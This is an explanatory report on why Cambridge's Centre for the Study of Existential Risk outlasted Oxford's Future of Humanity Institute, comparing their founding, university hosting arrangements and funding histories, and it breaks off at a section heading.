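# Why Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk outlasted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

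## What were the two centres, and what became of them?

Two British university centres turned human extinction and the collapse of civilisation into an academic subject. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Two years later CSER was still hiring, for a job that runs until 31 July 2029, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) notice.

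Judging by size and age, FHI might have seemed the more likely to last. It was seven years older, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the final report by Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page gives an undated figure of fourteen for its full-time team.

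### Two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered virus, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second category covers disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. If a nuclear war killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the next few centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

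The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, had set out the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper. The case for treating it separately depends on future people. A disaster that humanity recovers from kills those caught in it, while extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, and there could be a great many of them. People who accept this argument will give even a small chance of extinction a lot of weight, but those who doubt that we owe much to people who may never exist will see less reason for the separate category. The word "potential" in the definition is hard to define, because saying that humanity has lost its potential requires some view of what humanity ought to become.

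People at the two centres have drawn the boundary of existential risk slightly differently. Sandberg's definition, which is close to Bostrom's, covers humanity dying out early or losing its long-term potential. The stated aim of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Civilisations can collapse and recover, so the Cambridge phrase includes some global catastrophic risks that Bostrom's definition leaves out.

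### The two histories in outline

In the table and throughout this report, a centre's host unit is the part of the university that employs its staff, holds its money and is responsible for the centre.

| | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 2005 | 2012 |
| Founders | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Martin Rees, astronomer; Huw Price, philosopher; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype |
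| Host unit | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | At first the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH); now the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) |
| State in 2026 | Closed | Open and recruiting |

FHI began as a three-year project, initially funded by the IT entrepreneur James Martin through a cross-disciplinary school at Oxford, now called the Oxford Martin School. For several years it consisted of Bostrom and three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010 it shifted its focus to catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, larger grants followed, and the institute grew to its peak at the end of the decade.

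Rees, Price and Tallinn founded CSER in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, when FHI was nearly ten years old. Sandberg calls the two centres "sibling institutes", and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director.

According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed a few months later. In 2023, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which included CSER and still lists it as one of its three research centres, alongside two that work on artificial intelligence.

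### How a centre lives inside a university

A research centre at Oxford or Cambridge may have its own name, logo, director and website, but it usually has no legal personality separate from the university's. According to the preface to the University of Oxford's *Statutes*, the university first became a corporation by custom, under the common law, and Parliament confirmed that status in an Act of 1571. The Act incorporated "the Chancellor Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford" as a single body that could sue and be sued, and made corresponding provision for Cambridge. The colleges are separate bodies with their own charters. An ordinary research centre has no such standing, so the university, acting through the host unit, is the party to the centre's grants and employment contracts. A director who falls out with the host cannot simply leave and take the grants. FHI's AI governance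 team did leave in 2021, but it had to set up a new, independent organisation to do so.

The host unit therefore has much everyday power. Oxford's online repository files the final report of the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) under the Philosophy Faculty and, one level up, the Humanities division. FHI's money sat in an account within that faculty. The funder and then the university had to approve a grant, and then somebody had to get the money into the account. By Sandberg's count, that last step took 308 emails for one small grant, and FHI's administrators turned the number into a joke unit of work called "the Oxford".

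FHI also had to hire through its host. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg thinks this pushed the institute towards candidates whose work other academics could recognise. He writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. This is one side's account, but hiring through a host is normal, and Cambridge's arrangement looks similar on paper. In the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) notice, ITH seeks to make the appointment, and the new lecturer then joins CSER.

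Most research-only staff in British universities work on fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless the university renews them. This is usually because time-limited grants and gifts pay for their jobs, rather than the university's own recurrent budget, so the jobs end when the money does. For example, the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* notice advertises a post at CSER funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment until 30 September 2028.

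FHI used short contracts partly by preference, offering two or three years at a time. Sandberg defends the practice by arguing that a university can hardly ever fire anyone, so a short first contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He guesses that about 30% of people were offered an extension.

Fixed-term contracts leave a centre very exposed if its host turns against it. If a centre has forty researchers on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, about thirteen contracts run out every year. A host that stops both hiring and renewals can empty the centre in three years without dismissing anyone mid-contract. If the host stops only hiring, the centre shrinks more slowly, but it cannot replace anyone who leaves. FHI had chosen flexibility in whom it kept, so it regularly needed the faculty's permission just to stay the same size.

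The full economic cost of a research project is its direct costs plus its share of the university's shared costs, such as buildings, computing, the library, payroll and the staff who check grant accounts. Suppose a researcher's salary and pension come to £60,000 a year and the project's share of the other costs is £40,000, for a full economic cost of £100,000. Britain's public research councils normally pay 80% of this, which leaves the university to find £20,000. A charity or private donor may pay for the salary and little else, which leaves the university to find about £40,000.

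A centre can be rich while its host loses money, because not all donors pay overheads in full. The people who administer a large gift may therefore be much less pleased with it than the people who won it. Even when a donor covers the overheads, the host needs enough administrators to process the hires. In 2018 FHI won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. It was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Much of it was never spent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and to the freezes it later imposed.

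### Who can close a centre?

Formal authority at Oxford runs down from the university as a whole. According to the University of Oxford, its Council can make and repeal regulations below the level of the statutes, and can authorise other bodies to do the same. Centres are far below the Council, and the university's June 2024 organisation chart shows departments, including the Oxford Martin School, but leaves out their sub-units (University of Oxford, 2024).

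Public statements attribute FHI's end to two different bodies. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, a university spokesperson said of the closure that "Oxford University has taken the difficult decision". These accounts can both be true, since the faculty could have let the contracts lapse and the university could then have wound up what was left. But neither statement names the committee or officer who took the decision, which matters for any account of motive because the faculty and the central university may have had different reasons.

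Like Oxford, Cambridge is legally one corporation with its centres inside it, so legal independence does not explain why CSER survived and FHI did not. CSER continued when its host changed from CRASSH to ITH.

### The evidence is lopsided

Nearly all inside knowledge of the quarrel at Oxford comes from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg's report is the fullest source. He presents it as an oral history with input from colleagues, and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, posted the closing statement on the website. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article of November 2024. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle their work.

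Ough also asked Oxford for its account. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty of Philosophy in 2018, declined to comment. The university answered a detailed set of questions with the short statement it had already released, which said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. That statement and the university's comment in Cherwell total five sentences, two of which are tributes to the institute's work. The university did not explain in either what was wrong with the old structure.

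FHI's people have first-hand knowledge of the frozen posts and the emails, but they were not in the room when the faculty discussed them, so what they say about its motives is inference, sometimes angry inference. Their most useful testimony may be their criticism of FHI, since neither Sandberg nor Ó hÉigeartaigh had an obvious reason to make it look worse than it was. Sandberg writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to form a stable relationship with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before he went to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", a remark that Ough quotes.

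For CSER the problem is the reverse. The record is mostly official, consisting of the centre's account of itself on its website, its host's home page and a run of job notices. These are reliable for dates, posts and reporting lines, but they are meant to attract applicants, partners and donors, so they are unlikely to mention disputes with the finance office. People also tend to write long memoirs of an institute after it has closed. CSER may well have had its own 308-email grants without these sources mentioning them.

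## How was each centre set up?

FHI began with a grant and a director, and one of its first researchers was working there about seven months after the donor's gift. CSER had three eminent founders, and the national press covered its announcement immediately, but its first postdoctoral researchers started work almost three years later.

### Oxford: a gift and a director

Nick Bostrom was a fairly junior academic when he became director of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he lectured at Yale until 2002, then held a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2003 to 2005. These fellowships are fixed-term research jobs for people early in their careers. He became a professor in 2008.

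The donor, James Martin, had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his fortune lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology. He and Bostrom met in the early 2000s. Bostrom then learned through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI's staff used to say that Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but Ough calls this "lore" and admits that the details are hazy after twenty years.

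Martin made his gift in June 2005. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) put it at £60 million, while Ough puts it at over £70 million. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* page describes it as the largest donation in the university's history of more than 900 years.

The gift was an endowment, so the university would invest it and spend the returns. According to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*, it was meant to bring in about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity. The income went to the new James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which also studied climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics. FHI got a small share, enough to pay a few people for three years. The School later extended its support but stopped funding FHI directly in 2012, according to its page *The Future of Humanity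 Institute*.

The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page, still under construction, listed one person, the director, and had a notice that jobs would be advertised soon. It listed four research programmes: one on global catastrophic risks, two on improving human abilities and the ethics of doing so, and one on the effects of future technologies. Extinction was therefore one of several interests at the start, and the institute's agenda was more or less a list of what its director worked on.

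Bostrom told Ough that he was looking for "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work without a settled method. One of his earliest hires was Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians, an online community of people who wanted to use technology to transform human biology. Philosophy faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in the Ryle Room, where he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. He started in January 2006 and, like Bostrom, lodged in the home of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom hired three researchers in all and gave them no teaching duties.

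### One institute with two homes

The Faculty of Philosophy hosted FHI, but the institute's staff belonged to both the faculty and the School. Bostrom gave both as his address in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The School provided FHI's first funding, put it in contact with the School's other institutes, and was willing to support policy work abroad. According to Sandberg, Martin took a personal interest in FHI's research and spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford.

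Convenience is the most likely reason that a philosophy faculty hosted an institute that also wanted computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy in 2005 that the new School was "a virtual school in a way", without a central building. The School could pay for an institute more easily than it could house one, and Bostrom already had his fellowship in the philosophy faculty.

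FHI's desks were in Littlegate House, an office block full of small university centres, including the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Uehiro Centre, founded in 2003, was a natural ally. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked there, helped set FHI up and filled a notebook page with possible names for it. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" the older centre for a long time. The arrangement also gave FHI some intellectual cover, since work on the far future could pass as practical ethics.

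FHI had three years of funding for a handful of people, but this gave them little freedom. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre did the Oxford share of the work. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to produce what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. By his count, they wrote 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

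### Cambridge: three founders and an announcement

The idea for CSER came from a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. Huw Price, who was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, shared the cab with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an artificial intelligence accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) says in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he had never met anyone who took the danger so seriously, let alone someone from the software business.

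Price also knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist who was then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* had warned that civilisation might not survive to 2100. Price decided that he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, where the three met and agreed to found a centre.

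News of CSER spread before its official launch. A post on the LessWrong forum by betterthanwell (2012) quotes a notice from that April, which praised the people involved but warned that the results would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing". The centre's website followed in June. The University of Cambridge announced the plan cautiously in November, saying that the founders had come together "to propose a new centre". At that point CSER had no premises and no long-term funding. The university's *Existential Risk*, a document written for Britain's national assessment of research, dates CSER's founding to November 2012, when the centre was still a proposal.

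Price's remarks at the time suggest that the Cambridge centre was announced so early because publicity was part of its work. He accepted that the subject could sound like science fiction and thought this was dangerous, because it might keep serious researchers away. Cambridge's name could lend the subject "academic respectability", and the advisory board had the same purpose. By early 2014 the board had 26 scientists, including Stephen Hawking, the zoologist Robert May and the geneticist George Church, as Whitehead reported in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately chosen highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

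### The search for a host and for money

The Cambridge centre was respectable but still had to find money for salaries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director, told Hebden that people wrongly expected a university to fund any new centre with famous names attached.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk got its first money from Tallinn. His seed gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time, much of which went on writing grant applications. Two more donors followed: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to an effective altruist organisation, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. The centre said their gifts would support the same sort of activity for the coming year. The three gifts together were not enough to fund a research programme.

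By the summer of 2013, CRASSH, the university's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, had agreed to host CSER and provide logistical support. The university's Centre for Science and Policy offered help with contacts in government. Price's chair was in philosophy, so Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy would have been an obvious alternative, and it would have given CSER the same kind of home that FHI had at Oxford. Because CRASSH already worked across many subjects, a centre inside it had less need to persuade scholars in any single discipline that its work belonged to their field. However, CRASSH's remit did not cover the natural sciences, where many of the risks lay.

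The main hope for funding was the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of ambitious academic research. In January 2013 CSER and FHI applied to it together for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed the first two rounds but failed in the last. A second application, to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, also received good marks but no funding.

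In comments under his *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the European bid a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional disciplines. He said CSER had not simply asked Tallinn for more because Tallinn was already supporting several similar organisations, and because a centre with money from respected academic funders "probably looks more reputable" than one that lives mainly on its organisers' money. Seeking respectability made fundraising harder, since the funders who could confer it were also the ones most likely to find the subject odd.

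CSER had expected to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if the European bid succeeded, but it failed. In April 2015, Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers, and the first arrived that September. By August 2016, CSER had grown from one researcher to eight, according to an update from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016).

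### What FHI lent to Cambridge

Oxford's institute did much of the practical work of setting up the Cambridge centre. After the November announcement, Price contacted FHI about applying for grants together, and FHI lent him its academic manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER part-time while keeping his Oxford job. According to Sandberg, he worked on the bus between the two cities. Tallinn's gift paid FHI for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's hours, and FHI used the money to hire part-time cover. The Cambridge research assessment document dates his employment there from April 2015, more than two years after he began helping the centre.

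The loan mattered because none of the founders could work on CSER full-time. Price and Rees recruited advisers, met funders and dealt with the university, while Tallinn made introductions and helped with the website. They were too busy with other duties to handle the daily forms and emails, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that work would have been a poor use of their time.

FHI's motives were partly self-interested, since the joint bids would have paid for its own researchers too. But it also ranked the new centre among its highest priorities. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in 2013 that, besides the value of the research itself, a prominent centre at Cambridge would improve the whole field's reputation, and people of Rees's and Price's standing could reach policymakers and the public. FHI had been working on these questions for eight years by then and still wanted help gaining credibility.

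Ó hÉigeartaigh, who built CSER's daily relations with Cambridge, had also seen FHI's relations with Oxford from the inside. He was the former colleague who later wrote that FHI suffered heavily for being uncooperative. He may have avoided repeating its mistakes, but his remark about FHI is not evidence of how he dealt with Cambridge.

### What each beginning made easy and hard

FHI started quickly because one person chose the questions, picked people suited to them and could change direction without consulting co-founders. This helps to explain how a small institute with a strong interest in human enhancement could turn towards artificial intelligence within a few years. The early staff also seem to have enjoyed working this way.

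The way FHI was founded also gave it little reason to make friends in the university. Bostrom, its director, got the first grant from a donor's school through the development office, so he could hire without first building support across Oxford's departments. He had not held a senior post in the faculty that became his host. If the School's money ran out and relations with the faculty went bad, FHI would have few other protectors. But the founding did not make that outcome certain. Bostrom had well over a decade to find allies, and Sandberg himself criticises the institute for putting too little effort into university politics during those years.

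Without a large grant, CSER had to spend its early years building relationships with departments, funders and possible advisers. By 2016 it was working with Cambridge groups in machine learning, synthetic biology, food security and international law, among others. The founders needed such ties to get started, though they may not have foreseen how useful they would become.

In *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Tallinn recalled that the three founders had wanted three different centres: one with strong links to the British government, one that would make the topic more influential in the world, and one for deep academic research. CSER tried to be all three. Lalitha Sundaram, a biologist and one of its early researchers, remembered worrying that outsiders would dismiss it as a vanity project.

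CSER also could not use most of its first grants to hire administrators or fundraisers, and in 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre as "heavily ops-constrained", meaning short of people to run it. All its funding was due to end in September 2018, three years after its first researchers arrived.

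## Who paid for each centre, and does money explain the difference?

In March 2018, six months before CSER's funding was due to end, a Cambridge charity agreed to pay £668,145 towards its salaries over five years. That July, FHI won £13.3 million over three years from Open Philanthropy. The Cambridge award averaged about £134,000 a year, enough for two researchers at £60,000 each, while the Oxford award averaged about £4.4 million a year, 33 times as much. FHI closed less than six years later, and CSER still employs staff.

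### Oxford's money

The Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, provided most of FHI's funding in its first decade. Sandberg puts the School's original grant, with extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is less than £200,000 a year, which helps to explain why the institute stayed so small. The School then paid £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on the effects of future technology, and a private donor added £225,000. The programme's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which Sandberg thinks people have often misunderstood.

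Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurance companies), paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Insurers all relied on the same few computer models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could make many of them fail at once. Sandberg admits that the subject was not a natural fit for FHI. Individual donors gave another £760,000 before 2016.

Larger sums came after the success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, awarded FHI's researchers $1.8 million in its first round of grants. That year it also gave FHI and CSER a joint grant of £1 million, using money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The European Research Council, which had rejected the two centres' joint bid, also gave FHI €2 million for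 a project on decision-making under deep uncertainty.

After that, Open Philanthropy was the dominant funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is now called Coefficient Giving, the name under which Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* page lists its grants. It started with $115,652 for biosecurity in 2016. In March 2017 it gave $1,995,425, about £1.6 million, in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

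The £13.3 million followed in 2018. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, describes it as a package of awards. The money was largely for hiring, since the largest parts were for recruiting people to a training programme and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

Open Philanthropy also paid $1,586,224 for more places on the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at FHI, then $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020 and $3,121,861 for scholars again in 2021. With two smaller awards, the grants to FHI that Open Philanthropy lists add up to $20.4 million.

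### Cambridge's money

CSER could hire its first research team because of a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a charity set up by the investor John Templeton. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page lists $2,744,668 for a project under Price that ran from October 2015 to September 2018. Its *A Science of Global Risk* page lists $1,606,435, about 40% less, for a second project, led by Rees, that started in December 2019. The fourteen months between the two grants were a long time to go without this money for researchers' salaries.

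The Isaac Newton Trust helped fill the gap. Trinity College, the richest Cambridge college, founded the trust in 1988 to support teaching and research in the university. Its trustees are all senior Cambridge academics, according to the trust's *Our Charitable Status* page. The trust is a separate charity, but its trustees decide on grant applications from their colleagues.

CSER had a link to Trinity, the college the money came from, through Rees, who was Master there until 2012. But he had left six years before the award, and the Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* names only Price. CSER's grant was by far the largest on the list. The next largest was £100,000, for academics at risk, and most of the others were under £50,000.

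The money came from the Isaac Newton Trust's programme of "strategic" grants of up to £1 million over five years. The trustees began offering these larger grants after concluding in 2015 that they were holding too much unspent income. Under the conditions set out in the trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19, a project had to have strategic value for the university. Applications had to come through the chair of one of Cambridge's schools, which are six large groups of faculties, or through a pro-vice-chancellor if the bid crossed disciplines. The trust made seven of these grants in 2017–18, worth £1.9 million in all, and CSER received more than a third of that total.

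The trust usually requires recipients to find matching funds. *Fundraising Success*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, announced that the centre had found them and could continue its research from 2019 to 2024. It thanked nine other donors by name, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Ahren Innovation Capital and an individual, Luke Ding, but did not give the amounts.

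This list is less varied than it looks, because it also includes two organisations linked to Tallinn, one of CSER's founders. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. The fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, so Tallinn was still helping to pay for the centre, partly through other organisations, long after his seed gift.

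### What came after 2024?

No single grant replaced the 2019–2024 money. The Isaac Newton Trust prefers to help start projects and supports them for at most five years, so CSER could not expect it to keep paying.

CSER received its first replacement funding before the earlier money ran out. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) page describes a $1 million grant and reports that the institute's support had let CSER fund a director for five years. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023. The Grantham Foundation, one of the earlier donors, is paying for the environmental researcher whose job runs to September 2028.

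CSER has also received public money indirectly. The Economic and Social Research Council, part of the government's research funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), is paying £3.75 million for Evidence Exchange, a project that helps civil servants work with academics. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy leads the consortium, which includes six other universities, according to Swansea University (2026). CSER does only a small part of the work. The University of Cambridge notice for the researcher's job that ends on 31 July 2029 lists a top salary of £46,049 a year.

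That end date shows that CSER's jobs are still closely tied to its grants. Evidence Exchange started on 1 February 2026, according to UPEN (2026), a network of universities that work with policymakers, and it lasts three and a half years. Its funding therefore ends on the same day as the job. The notice gives "limited funding" as the reason for the fixed term.

A different kind of gift came recently from Carl Feinberg, a friend of Rees who made a fortune in financial software. He has endowed a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk within CSER. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the endowment only as "multi-million-dollar". If it were $5 million and paid out 4% a year, it would produce $200,000 a year, enough for a professor but not a research team. Rees calls the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", which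 implies that CSER was not yet permanent.

### How much did each centre depend on one funder?

Sandberg estimates that the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, with Amlin and private donors supplying 20% each. The sums he lists agree with this, as the School's two grants account for £2.5 million of the roughly £4.2 million from all three sources. That total leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $1.8 million (roughly £1.2 million). Including it lowers the School's share to just under half.

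Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 on total $20.3 million. The other large grant that may belong to this period is €2 million (about $2.2 million) from the European Research Council. If it is included, Open Philanthropy gave 90% of the combined $22.5 million.

The calculation for CSER is rougher. The known sums are the two Templeton grants, the Isaac Newton Trust's £668,145 (about $0.9 million at the time), the Future of Life Institute's $1 million and at least $0.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total below excludes CSER's share of the joint 2015 grant because the amount is unknown.

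| Centre and period | Largest known funder | Its grants | All known grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | £2.5m | £4.2m | 60% |
| FHI, from 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $20.3m | $22.5m | 90% |
| CSER, 2015–2023 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $4.4m | $6.5m | 67% |

These shares are upper limits, because any missing grant from another donor would lower them. CSER's is probably the most overstated, since nobody has published what the matching donors gave. If they matched the Isaac Newton Trust pound for pound, Templeton's share would drop to 59%. Open Philanthropy's share of FHI's funding would drop to 60% only if other donors gave about $11 million in unlisted grants. Small donations from the public probably fell far short of that.

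So CSER also relied heavily on one funder. Through luck or care, it had other donors by the time the second Templeton grant ended in November 2022.

### FHI did not run out of money

Much of the £13.3 million was never spent, so a shortage of money cannot explain why FHI shrank. Judging by funding alone, CSER was more likely than FHI to close.

According to its own account of the grant, Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13,428,434, slightly more than Sandberg's figure. It had committed $12,250,810 of this, roughly £9.4 million or 70%, and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy may therefore never have paid out some of the "unspent" money. A vacant post could leave FHI without a researcher and also weaken its claim to the rest of the grant.

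Sandberg blames the faculty for the vacancies. Open Philanthropy's page confirms that hiring was the bottleneck to watch, but it doesn't establish who was at fault for the delays. FHI was also choosy. Sandberg recalls that the institute often found applicants' interests too narrow, and it started the scholars programme partly for that reason.

FHI still had a willing donor when it lost permission to raise money. The freeze on fundraising would eventually have left it short of funds, since the 2018 grant was meant to last three years.

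### Why a host might not welcome £13 million

A large gift creates a lot of work for whoever has to hire people with it. If FHI had spent £4.4 million a year on researchers who cost £100,000 each, the full economic cost in the earlier example, it could have employed 44 people. If their contracts lasted two and a half years on average, the faculty would have had to fill or renew about 18 posts a year, on top of its own appointments.

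For each new post, somebody has to agree a job description and a salary grade, advertise, assemble a panel, check the candidate's right to work and perhaps arrange a visa. Somebody then has to find the new researcher a desk, charge the salary to the right grant and account for it to the funder. Ending a contract also takes work. For example, British employees who have been in a job for two years can be entitled to redundancy pay when a fixed-term contract runs out.

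A big laboratory science department does this all the time and has the staff for it. A philosophy faculty rarely needs to, because philosophers need no laboratories and few assistants. Hiring more administrators also takes time, and a good part of a three-year grant may be gone before they start. The faculty also gains less from the gift than its size suggests, because most of the money pays for research that its members did not choose.

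Open Philanthropy seems to have understood that administration was a problem. In November 2021 it recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational costs. A related Open Philanthropy grant page shows that this money went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, instead of through Oxford. Outside funders could pay for more help with the paperwork, but only the university could approve an Oxford contract.

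Overload is a reasonable explanation for slow hiring, and perhaps for a temporary halt, but a weaker one for a freeze that began in 2020 and was still in force near the institute's end. Over three years, a university as large as Oxford could have found more administrators or moved the institute to a unit with more experience of big grants. Either the faculty had other objections, or nobody with the power to fix the problem thought FHI was worth the trouble.

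### Did relying on one donor weaken FHI?

Open Philanthropy was still making grants more than a year after the freeze began, so FHI avoided the usual danger of relying on one donor, which is that the donor leaves. FHI's staff also did not feel that the foundation was dictating their research. Sandberg describes its money as unrestricted and says it left them free to expand as they thought best. This slightly overstates their freedom, since the 2018 package was for particular areas of work, though FHI had already chosen those areas.

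The stronger argument is that FHI's largest funder was at first inside Oxford and later outside it. Until 2014 it was the Martin School, whose leaders had their own reasons to want the institute to do well and could speak to the faculty as colleagues. From 2017 it was an American foundation with no formal role in the university. The foundation could offer money, and it approached the vice-chancellor, but the freeze remained.

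An outside foundation may also care more about a subject than about the institute that studies it. If researchers become unhappy at Oxford, a foundation that cares about AI governance can support them just as well somewhere else. This helps the researchers and their research but does nothing to keep the institute going, and each team that leaves makes the institute less worth defending.

There is little evidence that FHI closed because it depended on one donor. Oxford has never given that as a reason. Ten outside donors might have had no more influence over the faculty than one, and they would have made more work for its administrators. Relying on one donor probably mattered mostly because it let FHI grow so fast. A single decision by Open Philanthropy could give the institute more money than its host could handle.

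### Did Cambridge money tie CSER to Cambridge?

The Isaac Newton Trust's grant paid two salaries and also strengthened CSER's position within the university. The trust's rules required a senior university figure to argue that CSER was valuable to Cambridge. The award went to the School of Arts and Humanities, with Price as the named academic, which gave the School a stake in CSER's success. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes told supporters that the new funding marked CSER's change from a "start-up" group to an established part of the university. They had good reason to sound confident to that audience, but outside donors may well have taken the award as a sign that Cambridge meant to keep the centre.

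CSER's staff had also helped Cambridge in return. The Future of Life Institute reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop the proposal that won the university a Leverhulme Trust grant for a separate centre on the future of intelligence. None of the grant was for CSER, but it showed the university that CSER's staff could bring in money for others.

The School's grant may be a result of good relations with CSER more than a cause of them, since the School is unlikely to have backed a centre it wanted to be rid of. The same is true of the university's help with fundraising. In the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, the central fundraising office presents Feinberg's gift as the product of its work with CSER's directors. FHI, in stark contrast, was under a fundraising freeze in its last years, but this difference mainly reflects how each university already felt about its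 centre.

FHI's history is the best evidence that local money is not enough to keep a centre open. The Martin School gave it £2.5 million, nearly four times what CSER got from the Isaac Newton Trust, but FHI still closed. One possible reason is that the Martin School paid for FHI while a different part of Oxford, the Faculty of Philosophy, employed its staff. In Cambridge, the grant went to the School of Arts and Humanities, which also contained CSER's host unit. Timing may also have mattered, because the Martin School's money ended years before FHI's serious trouble began, while the Isaac Newton Trust's arrived just as CSER was about to run short.

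Feinberg's endowment is the strongest financial tie between CSER and Cambridge, because the university has accepted capital to maintain a professorship at the centre. But Feinberg discussed the gift with Connelly, who became director only in July 2023, so the gift cannot explain how CSER survived its first ten years.

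## How far was each centre built into its university?

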